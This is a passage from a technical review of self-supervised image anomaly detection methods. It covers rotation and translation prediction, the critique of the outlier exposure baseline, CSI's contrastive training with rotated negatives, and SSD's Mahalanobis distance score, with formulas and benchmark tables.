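Golan and El-Yaniv's classifier had a separate output for every combination of its transformations. The new network has three heads, which separately predict the rotation, the vertical shift and the horizontal shift, with ten outputs in all. It no longer predicts horizontal flips. Instead, the training program flips images horizontally at random, as is usual for image classifiers, so that the network learns to ignore whether an image is flipped.

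Let G(x) be the copy of image x with rotation r, vertical shift s and horizontal shift t. The anomaly score is

a(x) = −Σ_r Σ_s Σ_t [p_rot(r | G(x)) + p_vert(s | G(x)) + p_horiz(t | G(x))].

A network that recognises every transformation with certainty scores −108, because it adds three probabilities of 1 for each of the 36 copies. One that assigns equal probability to every option scores −33. The paper omits the minus sign from this formula too, although its text correctly uses the negative sum for a simpler detector based only on rotations.

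Hendrycks and colleagues tested this detector on one-class CIFAR-10. One baseline was outlier exposure, a network that learns to separate the normal class from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web. They first removed all CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images from that collection.

| Detector | Mean AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| One-class SVM on pixels | 58.8% |
| Deep SVDD | 64.8% |
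| Golan and El-Yaniv, as listed by Hendrycks and colleagues | 82.3% |
| Rotation alone | 83.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% |
| Rotation and translation | 90.1% |
| Rotation and translation with outlier exposure | 95.6% |

The figure for Golan and El-Yaniv is lower than the 86.0% they published, and lower even than the 85.2% they obtained with the simple score. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain the difference. The new method's lead shrinks from 7.8 points to 4.1 if the published 86.0% is used, but that is still a clear improvement.

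Predicting translations as well as rotations raised AUROC by 6.8 points on average, but by much more for some classes. With deer as the normal class, AUROC rose from 77.2% to 92.7%, while with horses it rose from 93.7% to 96.5%. A translation changes where things are in the frame, so it is unclear why deer should benefit so much more. Perhaps predicting rotations alone had already taught the network most of what was useful for horses.

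The new method beat outlier exposure on eight of the ten classes. It scored lower on frogs (90.9% against 93.3%) and airplanes (77.5% against 87.6%). An airplane can appear at many angles against a plain sky, which may make its rotation and position less informative. Golan and El-Yaniv's detector was also weak on airplanes.

For the combined method, Hendrycks and colleagues also trained the network to give uniform predictions on the outliers. They rotated and shifted the outliers in the same way as the normal images. Otherwise the network could have told the two groups apart by traces of the transformations, such as the filled-in strip at the edge of a shifted image, without learning anything about their content. The combined method did better than rotation and translation prediction alone on every class and raised the result for airplanes to 90.4%.

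### ImageNet-30

For a harder test, Hendrycks and colleagues chose 30 ImageNet classes, including acorns, banjos, mosques, stingrays and volcanoes. They picked classes with no obvious overlap, avoiding pairs such as bees and honeycombs. Each class has 1,300 training images and 100 test images. ImageNet supplies only 50 of the test images, so they collected the other 50 themselves. The network's input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

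| Detector | Mean AUROC on ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 56.1% |
| Rotation | 65.3% |
| Rotation and translation | 77.9% |
| Rotation with self-attention | 81.6% |
| Rotation and translation with self-attention | 84.8% |
| Rotation, translation and resizing with self-attention | 85.7% |

Rotation prediction alone did poorly here, scoring 18 points lower than on CIFAR-10. Adding translation raised the score by 12.6 points. Adding self-attention instead, which helps a network relate distant parts of an image, raised it by 16.3 points without changing the task. The two gains overlap, since translation added only 3.2 points to a network that already had self-attention. Finally, having the network also predict whether the image had been resized added 0.9 points.

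The largest single improvement came from the architecture. Another change of architecture, to a Wide RevNet, raised the score for rotation alone from 65.3% to 77.5%. The ablation therefore makes it hard to credit the final 85.7% to the auxiliary tasks themselves. It also weakens the comparison with outlier exposure, because Hendrycks and colleagues list no result for outlier exposure with self-attention.

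### Shape, texture and rival explanations

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrated their explanation with a picture of a zebra. A classifier may recognise a zebra by its stripes alone, but the stripes look much the same when the animal is upside down. To predict the rotation, a network has to use the animal's shape, such as where the legs are relative to the back. Rotation prediction may therefore help the network learn features that it can neglect in ordinary classification. In a draft dated October 2019, they called this "a possible reason" for the gains in robustness, which seems suitably cautious.

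Some of the results fit the explanation. Self-attention, which Hendrycks and colleagues added so that the network would compare regions across the whole image, helped a great deal on ImageNet-30. The labelled CIFAR-10 detector gained most, 9.5 points of AUROC, on texture photographs, which have surface patterns but no object with a recognisable shape. But none of the experiments measured whether the networks relied on shape. A network could also predict a picture's rotation from the position of the sky, and such a network would also be uncertain about a close-up of fabric or gravel.

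Rotation prediction shows the network four times as many versions of each image, and a NeurIPS reviewer suggested that extra data of this kind would improve any method. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on rotated images without training it to predict the rotation. Its accuracy on degraded images fell from 72.3% to 63.7%, whereas adding rotation prediction had raised it to 76.9%. The gain in robustness evidently came from learning to tell the rotations apart rather than from the extra data. They ran this comparison only for degraded images, so applying the result to anomaly detection is an extrapolation.

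The other two reviewers of Hendrycks and colleagues asked what was special about rotations, and whether any other auxiliary task would have worked as well. One of them raised the paper's rating slightly after reading the reply but still leaned towards rejection, because the paper had no experiments that replaced rotation with a different task. The objection was fair, because if many unrelated tasks gave similar gains, the explanation would have to be more general than shape, for instance that a second task of any kind stops the network from relying on a few convenient features.

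Hendrycks and colleagues also tested two other self-supervised methods in the one-class experiments on CIFAR-10. Deep InfoMax, which trains features to preserve as much information about the image as possible, reached 57.9%, slightly worse than an SVM on raw pixels. Invariant Information Clustering, which groups images without labels and trains the network to put geometrically altered versions of an image in the same group, reached 67.4%. This second method trains the network to ignore rotations, while rotation prediction trains it to detect them. The results suggest that the choice of self-supervised task matters, but the comparison isn't a clean test because the methods also differ in how they turn features into an anomaly score.

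Later work extended the idea beyond rotation. Ahmed and Courville, in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, found that auxiliary objectives improved a classifier's ability to detect unfamiliar kinds of object, and argued that such anomalies matter more in practice than images from a different dataset. *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) used seven transformations as tasks: rotation, translation, noise, blur, sharpening, colour distortion and cutting out part of the image. Its detector combines the outputs of the separate heads into one score, much as Hendrycks and colleagues combined the outputs of their three heads.

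Rotation prediction may also help for a different reason, at least with one normal class. Wang, Wang and colleagues, who studied rotation in that setting, describe such methods as using rotated images to generate pseudo-anomalies. On this view, a picture of a horse on its side stands in for the real anomalies missing from training. The network learns where the normal class ends by learning to separate sideways horses from upright ones. Rotation prediction is then somewhat like outlier exposure, except that it makes its outliers from the normal images.

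### The dispute over outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from their one-class results that self-supervised methods can "surpass fully supervised methods". That wording is too strong, because full supervision would normally mean training on labelled examples of the anomalies the detector has to find, and the supervised baseline never saw any. With horses as the normal class, for example, it learned to separate horses from miscellaneous web images, then had to flag cats, trucks and ships, which its training set excluded. A network trained on horses and labelled examples of the other nine classes would have been a much stronger baseline.

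The outlier exposure baseline was much weaker than it should have been, which makes beating it without using any outliers less impressive. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, repeated the experiment with the same normal images and collections of outliers. They used the same loss function, focal loss, which gives more weight to examples that the network classifies poorly, and also tried an ordinary two-way classifier with the standard loss.

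| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Focal loss with outliers, Hendrycks and colleagues | 87.3% | 56.1% |
| Focal loss with outliers, Ruff and colleagues | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Ordinary classifier with outliers, Ruff and colleagues | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| Best self-supervised detector without outliers, Hendrycks and colleagues | 90.1% | 85.7% |

The retrained baseline reversed the ranking on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary classifier scored slightly above the 95.6% that Hendrycks and colleagues reached by combining self-supervision with outliers, so the auxiliary task no longer seemed to add anything once outliers were available. Ruff and colleagues list the 85.7% on ImageNet-30 as a result with outlier exposure, but Hendrycks and colleagues report it for self-supervision alone.

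Ruff and colleagues couldn't say why the original baseline had done so badly, because the code for that experiment was not public. Changing the setting that controls the focal loss made little difference. They suggested that Hendrycks and colleagues may not have balanced the number of normal images and outliers in each training batch. That would be a serious problem on ImageNet-30, where there were 1,300 normal images and an enormous collection of outliers. If the batches had the same imbalance, a network could do well in training by labelling every image an outlier. The result of 56.1%, barely above chance, looks more like a failure of this kind than a limit of the method.

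The classifier also needed surprisingly few outliers. With 64 random outliers, Ruff and colleagues exceeded 85.7% on ImageNet-30, and with 128 they matched the self-supervised methods on CIFAR-10. CSI then raised the best self-supervised results to 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and 91.6% on ImageNet-30. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) extended the experiments in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* and beat the new ImageNet-30 figure with about 256 outliers. Even outliers from a single class that was absent from the test anomalies worked fairly well.

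This contradicts the usual intuition that anomalies can differ from normal data in too many ways for a small sample to represent them. An ordinary two-way classifier only has to find a boundary between the normal images and the outliers it has seen, so an unfamiliar anomaly could easily fall on the normal side. To guard against this, Ruff and colleagues also tried a hypersphere classifier, which gathers the features of normal images around a point and pushes those of outliers away from it. If d is the squared distance of an image's features from that point, the loss is d for a normal image and −log(1 − e^(−d)) for an outlier. The anomaly score is also d, so an anomaly can pass as normal only if its features land close to the point.

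This precaution helped when there were very few outliers. Liznerski and colleagues found that the hypersphere classifier was better with up to about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet-30, but the ordinary classifier overtook it with more. In the most extreme test, they trained on a single outlier. They used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the most helpful one, repeatedly varying the choice and keeping the images that gave the best results. On ten ImageNet classes, the best single outlier for each class gave the hypersphere classifier an average AUROC of 79.3% and the ordinary classifier 75.5%.

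Nobody could achieve this in practice, because the search chose the outlier using the AUROC on the test anomalies. With the least helpful outlier, the ordinary classifier's AUROC fell to 26.3%, far worse than guessing. The least helpful images often had colours similar to the normal class, so a single outlier that resembles the normal data may be worse than one that plainly differs from it.

Ruff and colleagues proposed that an outlier is so informative because a natural photograph contains structure at many scales, from fine texture to overall layout, so each image would provide many examples of what the normal class does not look like. To test this, they blurred the 64 outliers for ImageNet-30, which removes the fine detail first, and AUROC dropped quickly even with slight blurring. This is consistent with their hypothesis, but the network may instead have learned to separate sharp normal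 images from blurred outliers by sharpness alone, which is useless when the test anomalies are sharp too. Noisy images had failed as outliers for a similar reason. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich reported that the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern.

The success of outlier exposure also depends on the kind of outliers used. For ImageNet-30, the outliers came from ImageNet-22K, a larger version of the same collection, with the 1,000 standard classes removed. Normal images, outliers and test anomalies were therefore all photographs of much the same style and differed mainly in what they showed, which made the conditions very favourable for outlier exposure.

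Under less favourable conditions, the advantage shrank or disappeared. When Liznerski and colleagues treated one class as the anomaly and all the others as normal, the detectors needed many more outliers to perform well. On a dataset of textures, the ordinary classifier reached only 73.3% with the full collection of outliers. MVTec-AD contains photographs of manufactured objects with small defects, and training on pictures of everyday things such as cats and trucks does little to help a network detect them. The ordinary classifier reached about 66% on this dataset and the hypersphere classifier about 70%, compared with roughly 99% for the leading methods. On Fashion-MNIST, with grey versions of CIFAR-100 images as outliers, the best detector that Liznerski and colleagues trained from scratch scored 87.7%, below the 93.5% that Golan and El-Yaniv had obtained from the normal images alone.

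## CSI (2020): contrasting images with rotated copies of themselves

Outlier exposure needs a set of outliers that suits the data, and often there is none. CSI, short for contrasting shifted instances, uses no outliers and still improves considerably on earlier self-supervised detectors. During training, it pushes the features of an image away from those of its rotated copies, and it also trains a head to predict the rotation, as the 2019 method did. Pushing features apart is a technique from contrastive learning, which by 2020 had become the leading way to learn image features without labels.

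### Contrastive learning

CSI builds on SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) proposed in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. During training, SimCLR makes two views of every image in a batch. Each view is a random crop, enlarged to the original size, with altered colours and sometimes a flip or a blur. The two views of one image form a positive pair, and the views of all other images in the batch are negatives. The network learns to give positives similar features and negatives different ones. For example, one view of a spaniel might show its head in greenish tones and the other its whole body in grey, and the network has to match the two among views of hundreds of other photographs.

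An encoder f turns each view v into features, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns these into a shorter vector z(v). The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them,

sim(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If v⁺ is the other view of the same image, the loss for v is

ℓ(v) = −log [ exp(sim(z(v), z(v⁺))/τ) / Σ_{u≠v} exp(sim(z(v), z(u))/τ) ],

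where u runs over every other view in the batch, including v⁺. This is the ordinary classification loss for the task of picking v⁺ out of the batch.

The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose v has a similarity of 0.9 to its positive, and of 0.3 and 0.1 to two negatives. CSI uses τ = 0.5, which gives a fraction of 0.67 and a loss of 0.41. At τ = 0.1, the fraction is 0.997 and the loss is nearly zero, so training would hardly move these vectors. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives that are almost as similar as the positive.

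The network learns different features depending on how the views differ. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops of one picture usually share the same colours, so a network can match them by colour alone unless training distorts the colours. When Tack and colleagues used SimCLR for anomaly detection on one-class CIFAR-10, removing colour distortion lowered AUROC from 87.9% to 78.8%, and removing cropping lowered it to 55.7%.

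### Treating a rotated copy as another image

A drawback of contrastive learning with a single normal class is that every negative is another normal image, so training on dogs pushes the vectors of different dog images apart. With very large batches, the best solution spreads the vectors evenly in all directions. Sohn and colleagues point out that any anomaly will then lie close to some normal image.

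SimCLR doesn't rotate its views, since matching an image to its rotated copies can make the features worse for classification. Tack and colleagues instead used the rotated copies as negatives. They call a transformation used this way a shifting transformation, because it is meant to shift an image out of the training distribution. Each image enters the batch at all four angles, with two random views per angle. For a view of a dog turned by 90 degrees, the only positive is the other view of that dog turned by 90 degrees. Views of the same dog at 0, 180 and 270 degrees are negatives, as are views of other dogs.

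In the code that Tack and colleagues released, a batch contains two views of each of 128 images at each of four angles, or 1,024 views in total. Each view has 1,022 negatives. Only six show the same image at another angle, but 768 are at a different angle from the view, so the network can lower its loss a good deal by separating the four orientations.

CSI also adds a head to the encoder that predicts the rotation. Write r_v for the angle of view v, and p_rot(r_v | v) for the probability the head gives to that angle. The combined loss is the average, over all views in the batch, of

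ℓ(v) − λ log p_rot(r_v | v).

Tack and colleagues set λ to 1 in all their experiments.

Sohn and colleagues developed contrastive learning with rotated copies at the same time as CSI, but without the rotation head. They reasoned that the rotated copies take up some of the available directions, which confines the upright images to a smaller region and makes anomalies easier to isolate. *Needle in a Haystack* (2026) evaluated their version for finding rare malignant cells in microscope images.

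### The anomaly score

CSI's score combines similarity to the nearest training image, the length of the feature vector, and the output of the rotation head. Tack and colleagues define it as a normality score, so the formulas here reverse its sign.

The basic score uses the vector z(x) of a new image x and the vectors of the training images x_m:

a_con(x) = −max_m sim(z(x_m), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖.

CSI scores an image by multiplying its similarity to the nearest training image by the length of its feature vector. An image looks anomalous if its vector is short or points in an unusual direction.

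The full score adds up this evidence over the four rotations and includes the rotation head:

a(x) = −Σ_r [ c_r · max_m sim(z(R_r(x_m)), z(R_r(x))) · ‖z(R_r(x))‖ + d_r · h_r(R_r(x)) ].

R_r(x) is x rotated by angle r, and h_r is the rotation head's raw output for the correct angle, before the softmax. The detector compares each rotated copy with training images rotated by the same angle. The weight c_r is 1 divided by the average vector length of the training images at that angle, and d_r is 1 divided by their average h_r. An average training image therefore scores −1 for each part at each angle, or −8 in total.

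Suppose the training vectors at one angle have an average length of 10. A normal image with a similarity of 0.95 and a length of 9.5 adds −0.90 to the contrastive part of the score. An anomaly with a similarity of 0.80 and a length of 6 adds −0.48, which is higher and therefore indicates a more anomalous image.

Finally, the detector computes this score for many random views of the image and averages the results. The weights raise AUROC only slightly on CIFAR-10, but by about half a point on the CIFAR-100 superclasses and ImageNet-30. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes the rules for combining the scores as heuristic and open to improvement. For example, the training loss doesn't imply that the similarity and the length should be multiplied.

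### Why familiar images get longer vectors

Tack and colleagues found that a vector's length alone is a better score than similarity alone. This is odd because the loss depends only on cosines, which don't change when a vector is doubled. The following AUROCs come from networks trained with the full CSI loss and scored without the rotation head.

| One-class dataset | Similarity only | Length only | Both |
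|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 86.6% | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet-30 | 83.2% | 88.6% | 89.3% |

CSI suggests that lengthening vectors is an easy way to make two views more similar. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.80. If training moves them outwards to (6, 1) and (6, −1), the distance between them is still 2, but their cosine rises to 0.95.

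Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) give a more exact account in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*. Because changing a vector's length doesn't affect the loss, the gradient has no component along the vector, and every training step moves the vector at right angles to itself. By Pythagoras' theorem, this always makes the vector longer. For example, a vector of length 3 that moves 1 unit sideways ends up with a length of √10, or about 3.16. Vectors for common kinds of input receive the most steps and should grow the most, while training never directly lengthens the vectors of anomalies.

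Their experiments support this. In a simulation with four classes of unequal frequency, the more frequent classes had longer vectors. They also trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10, and its vectors were slightly shorter for test images than for training images, and much shorter for CIFAR-100 images. When they trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the CIFAR-10 images had the shorter vectors, so the effect doesn't come from one dataset having plainer pictures.

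The geometric argument is exact for a vector that can move freely, but a network produces all its vectors with the same weights, so lengthening one can shorten another. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that shrinks the vectors. Draganov and colleagues leave open how closely a vector's length must track an input's difference from the training data. *von Mises-Fisher Loss* (2021) earlier offered a different explanation for classifiers trained with cosines. It proposed that an ambiguous input's vector is pulled in several directions at once and stays near the origin if these pulls cancel.

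The length of a feature vector isn't a reliable sign of familiarity in every network. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that natural outliers such as the NINCO images tend to have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, and concluded that scores based on length might need special training. CSI's contrastive loss is one kind of training that seems to give familiar images longer vectors.

### Results with one normal class

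Tack and colleagues compared CSI with the rotation and translation method of Hendrycks and colleagues:

| One-class dataset | Rotation and translation (2019) | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 79.8% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet-30 | 85.7% | 91.6% |

The 79.8% comes from their own run of the older method. The CSI results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-30 are from single runs, but the gaps are probably too large to be due to chance. On ImageNet-30, the 85.7% also depended on self-attention and a resizing task. Rotation and translation reached only 77.9% with the plain ResNet-18 that CSI uses, so the improvement on the same architecture is nearly 14 points. Sohn and colleagues independently obtained similar gains, with 92.5% on CIFAR-10 and 86.5% on CIFAR-100.

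CSI improved most on classes where rotation prediction had been weak. It reached 83.9% on insects and 81.5% on non-insect invertebrates, two CIFAR-100 superclasses on which Golan and El-Yaniv's classifier did worse than an SVM on raw pixels. People photograph these animals from all angles, so the gain probably comes more from the contrastive features than from rotation.

Tack and colleagues also retrained the older methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Rotation prediction alone scored 88.4%, up from the published 83.3%, and adding translation raised it to 89.8%. That is a gain of 1.4 points, compared with the 6.8 Hendrycks and colleagues had found. For deer, the normal class that had gained most from translation, rotation alone rose from 77.2% to 89.4%. Much of the earlier gain from translation seems to have depended on the network and how it was trained.

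Some pairs of classes were still hard to separate, often in only one direction. A network trained on cats detected dogs with an AUROC of 67.0%, while one trained on dogs detected cats with 90.3%. CSI reached 72.3% on cars when trained on trucks, but 95.0% on trucks when trained on cars. An average over nine anomaly classes can hide a poor result on the one that most resembles the normal class.

### Results with several classes

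In the unlabelled multi-class setting, Tack and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10 without its labels. With CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, CSI reached 89.2%, compared with 82.3% for rotation and translation. They then trained on all 30 classes of ImageNet-30 and used eight other datasets as anomalies. The last two columns show detectors that used class labels, for comparison.

| Anomalies for ImageNet-30 | Rotation and translation, no labels | CSI, no labels | Ordinary classifier with MSP, labels | CSI, labels |
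|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 74.5% | 90.5% | 88.0% | 94.6% |
| Dogs | 77.8% | 97.1% | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Pets | 70.0% | 85.2% | 95.0% | 97.4% |
| Flowers | 86.3% | 94.7% | 89.7% | 96.2% |
| Food | 71.6% | 89.2% | 79.8% | 88.9% |
| Places365 | 53.1% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 94.0% |
| Caltech-256 | 70.0% | 87.1% | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| Textures | 89.4% | 96.9% | 90.1% | 97.4% |

Places365 shows the weakness of rotation prediction most clearly, because scenes nearly always have a right way up. All the earlier self-supervised detectors in the comparison scored between 51% and 53.1% on it, barely better than chance. CSI scored 78.3%, a large improvement but still well below the 90.5% of an ordinary classifier with labels. CSI without labels did better than the classifier on five of the eight collections, so Tack and colleagues can fairly describe their unlabelled results there as comparable to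 those of supervised baselines. The description is too generous for Places365 and the pets.

When labels are available, CSI treats views as positives if they share both a class and a rotation. This makes the separate rotation head unnecessary. A linear classifier then predicts the class and rotation together, and the detector combines the classifier's outputs for the four rotated copies of an image before taking the MSP.

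On labelled CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, an ordinary classifier reached 85.8%. Contrastive learning with labels but no rotation reached 88.6%, adding rotation raised this to 90.5%, and combining the four rotated copies raised it to 92.2%. Accuracy on the ten classes also rose, from 93.0% to 96.1%. ImageNet-30 gives stronger evidence for rotation. Labelled contrastive learning without rotation did worse than the ordinary classifier on five of the eight collections there, but adding rotation made it better on all eight, even without combining copies. These are the developers' own results, and OpenOOD later tested CSI independently.

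### Artefacts in resized test images

While running these tests, Tack and colleagues found a fault in two of the most popular sets of anomalies for CIFAR-10. Both come from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which introduced ODIN. The paper shrank photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes, and from Tiny ImageNet to 32 by 32 pixels to match CIFAR. A faulty resizing step left artificial noise in the small images, so a detector could recognise them from the noise alone.

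To show this, Tack and colleagues wrote a detector with no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, a measure of roughness called total variation, and scores an image by how far its total is from the training images' average. They also made new test sets with a sound resizing procedure.

| Detector trained on CIFAR-10 | LSUN, original | LSUN, corrected | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, corrected |
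|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughness only | 95.7% | 44.1% | 90.5% | 52.8% |
| Rotation and translation, no labels | 92.8% | 81.6% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| CSI, no labels | 97.5% | 90.3% | 97.6% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary classifier with MSP, labels | 90.7% | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.4% |

On the original LSUN images, the roughness detector beat the labelled classifier as well as rotation and translation prediction. On the corrected sets, it did about as well as guessing, or worse.

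The artefacts affected some methods more than others. Rotation and translation prediction scored 11.2 points lower on the corrected LSUN set than on the original, while the labelled classifier scored 3.2 points lower. As a result, the self-supervised method beat the classifier on both original sets but lost to it on both corrected ones. Part of the 3.6-point lead over ODIN that Golan and El-Yaniv's transformation score had on shrunken Tiny ImageNet images may therefore have come from the artefacts.

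The corrected sets also contain different photographs, so resizing may not explain the whole drop in the table. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) tested the effect of resizing more directly by shrinking LSUN images in several ways. Nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest, produced the images with the most jagged edges and the closest resemblance to the original test set. Existing detectors had unusually low false positive rates on these images. Resized scene images are still common in this research. For example, *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tests on LSUN and a similar collection, iSUN, both at 32 by 32 pixels. It is therefore worth checking how such a test set was made before relying on a high score.

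### Which parts of the method help

On one-class CIFAR-10, rotation can help or hurt anomaly detection, depending on how training uses it. Plain SimCLR reaches an AUROC of 87.9%. When Tack and colleagues added rotation to the random views, rotated copies became positives, so the network learned to ignore orientation and AUROC fell to 76.5%. Full CSI reaches 94.3% by treating rotated copies as negatives, which trains the network to represent orientation.

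The 94.3% also includes the rotation head. Separating the two parts of the loss gives a more modest picture:

| Training loss | AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | 87.9% |
| Rotation head only | 88.6% |
| SimCLR with rotated copies as negatives | 91.6% |
| Both parts (CSI) | 94.3% |

Each row uses the anomaly score that matches its loss, so both training and scoring vary between rows. A further experiment kept the fully trained network and changed only the score. With one upright view of each image and no use of rotation at test time, AUROC was 91.3%, 3.4 points above SimCLR. Training with rotations therefore improves the features themselves, which the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues had not settled. Scoring the rotated copies and averaging over random views adds the remaining 3 points.

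The rotation head benefited even more. It scored 88.6% when trained alone and 93.8% when trained with the contrastive loss and then used as the only score, half a point below full CSI. Rotation prediction is a much better anomaly score when the network has also learned to tell individual images apart.

To test whether rotation helps because it improves features in general, Tack and colleagues trained SimCLR and CSI on unlabelled CIFAR-10, froze the networks, and trained a linear classifier on each to recognise the ten classes. SimCLR reached 90.48% accuracy and CSI 90.19%, so rotation hadn't made the features any better for classification. The benefit seems specific to detecting anomalies, although the detection scores come from networks trained on a single class and the accuracies from networks trained on all ten.

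Tack and colleagues favour the idea that rotated images serve as substitutes for real anomalies. *Enhancing Anomaly Detection Generalization through Knowledge Exposure* (2024) adds that how well this works should depend on the object, since cats appear in many orientations but cars are rarely seen on their side. CSI's CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation well for cars, its best class at 99.1%, and cats, its worst at 86.4%. They fit less well for frogs, which also appear at many angles, yet CSI scores 95.1% on them.

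A result from Sohn and colleagues also counts against the idea that the copies stand in for anomalies. They improved detection by using horizontally flipped copies as negatives, reaching 90.7% with flips alone and 93.7% with flips and rotations together. A flipped dog still looks like a normal dog, so it is a poor stand-in for an anomaly. They take this as support for their own explanation, that the extra copies make the normal images occupy a smaller region.

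Tack and colleagues tried using real outliers as negatives and found that detection got worse. They think this happened because the contrastive loss also trains the network to distinguish the outliers from one another, which is unnecessary. But the loss trains the network to distinguish rotated images from one another too, and using those images improves detection. If rotated images worked only as substitutes for outliers, it would be surprising for them to work better than real outliers.

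### Choosing a transformation

Rotation isn't the right choice for every dataset, so Tack and colleagues proposed a way to test transformations without anomalies. They train plain SimCLR on the normal data, transform some normal images, and measure how well the basic score separates the transformed images from the originals. They call this AUROC the transformation's "OOD-ness" and recommend choosing a transformation with high OOD-ness. The table shows six candidates on one-class CIFAR-10, where SimCLR alone scores 87.9%.

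| Transformation | OOD-ness | AUROC as a positive | AUROC as a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffling the parts of the image | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Cutting out a patch | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Noise | 74.4% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Edge filter | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |

The rule works for identifying the two best transformations but is less reliable in the middle of the table, where cutting out a patch has a higher OOD-ness than blur or noise but helps less. Every candidate works better as a negative than as a positive. Combining rotation with noise, blur or shuffling raised AUROC only slightly, to about 94.6%.

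Texture photographs are a better test of the rule, because they look much the same at any angle. Tack and colleagues used varied textures as the normal data and photographs of textiles as the anomalies. Rotation had an OOD-ness of 50.6%, compared with 75.7% for noise, so SimCLR couldn't tell rotated textures from upright ones. As the rule predicts, rotation lowered AUROC from 70.3% to 65.9%, and noise raised it to 80.1%. Training a network to separate images that don't meaningfully differ evidently makes detection worse. The same problem could arise with other data that have no fixed orientation, such as aerial photographs or pictures of steel surfaces.

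The rule is incomplete because OOD-ness measures only how different transformed images look, while Tack and colleagues say the images should look out-of-distribution but still be meaningful. Replacing every picture with random static would probably score very highly and teach the network little, so someone still has to choose sensible candidates. Six transformations on one dataset are also weak evidence for a general rule. *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* includes a procedure for selecting transformations to suit the dataset, and later studies examined the choice more systematically.

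### Training and test costs

CSI takes a lot of computation to train. Tack and colleagues made 1,000 passes through the data, using eight views of each image in every pass. For the 5,000 training images of a single CIFAR-10 class, that comes to 40 million views, about 37 times as many transformed images as Golan and El-Yaniv used. At the same batch size, CSI needs four times as many steps per pass as SimCLR, because each image fills four places in the batch. In the one-class setting, training has to be repeated for each normal class.

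Testing is also slow, because Tack and colleagues' evaluation command uses ten random views at each of four rotations, so the network runs 40 times per image. They report an AUROC of 94.1% on CIFAR-10 with 40 random samples and 92.2% with four, presumably one for each angle. Fixing the size of the random crops at 54% of the image raised the result with 40 samples to 94.3%.

The detector must also compare each new image with the stored training vectors. To speed this up, Tack and colleagues grouped the vectors into clusters and kept only the centres. With 1% as many centres as training images, AUROC fell by just 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on ImageNet-30.

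## SSD (2021): contrastive features and a distance score

*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) is a much simpler detector than CSI, which needs rotated copies, a rotation head and up to 40 runs of the network for each test image. SSD trains a network on unlabelled images with the ordinary contrastive loss, then scores a new image by how far its features lie from those of the training images. It has no rotation task, so its results help show how much rotation adds.

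### Measuring distance in the feature space

The first step is SimCLR training on the unlabelled normal images. SSD then discards the projection head and keeps the encoder. In the second step, it computes the features of every training image, scales each feature vector to length 1, and calculates the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary in each direction. Write f(x) for the scaled features of a new image x. The anomaly score is

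a(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. The training features vary most along one direction, next most along a second at right angles to it, and so on. If λ_i is the variance along the i-th direction, and d_i is how far f(x) lies from the mean in that direction, the score equals

a(x) = Σ_i d_i² / λ_i.

A deviation therefore counts for more in a direction where normal images hardly vary.

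Suppose there are only two features, both with a mean of 0. The first has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.04, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.2. A normal image at (3, 0.1) has a Euclidean distance of 3.0 from the mean, and an anomaly at (0.5, 1) has a distance of only 1.1, so the normal image looks more anomalous. Its Mahalanobis score is 9/4 + 0.01/0.04 = 2.5, while the anomaly scores 0.25/4 + 1/0.04 = 25.1. The anomaly is five standard deviations from the mean along the second feature, but Euclidean distance doesn't account for how much more the first feature varies.

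*Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* found that contrastive features vary much more in several directions than in others, and that these high-variance directions can help or hurt detection depending on the score. The Mahalanobis distance reduces their influence.

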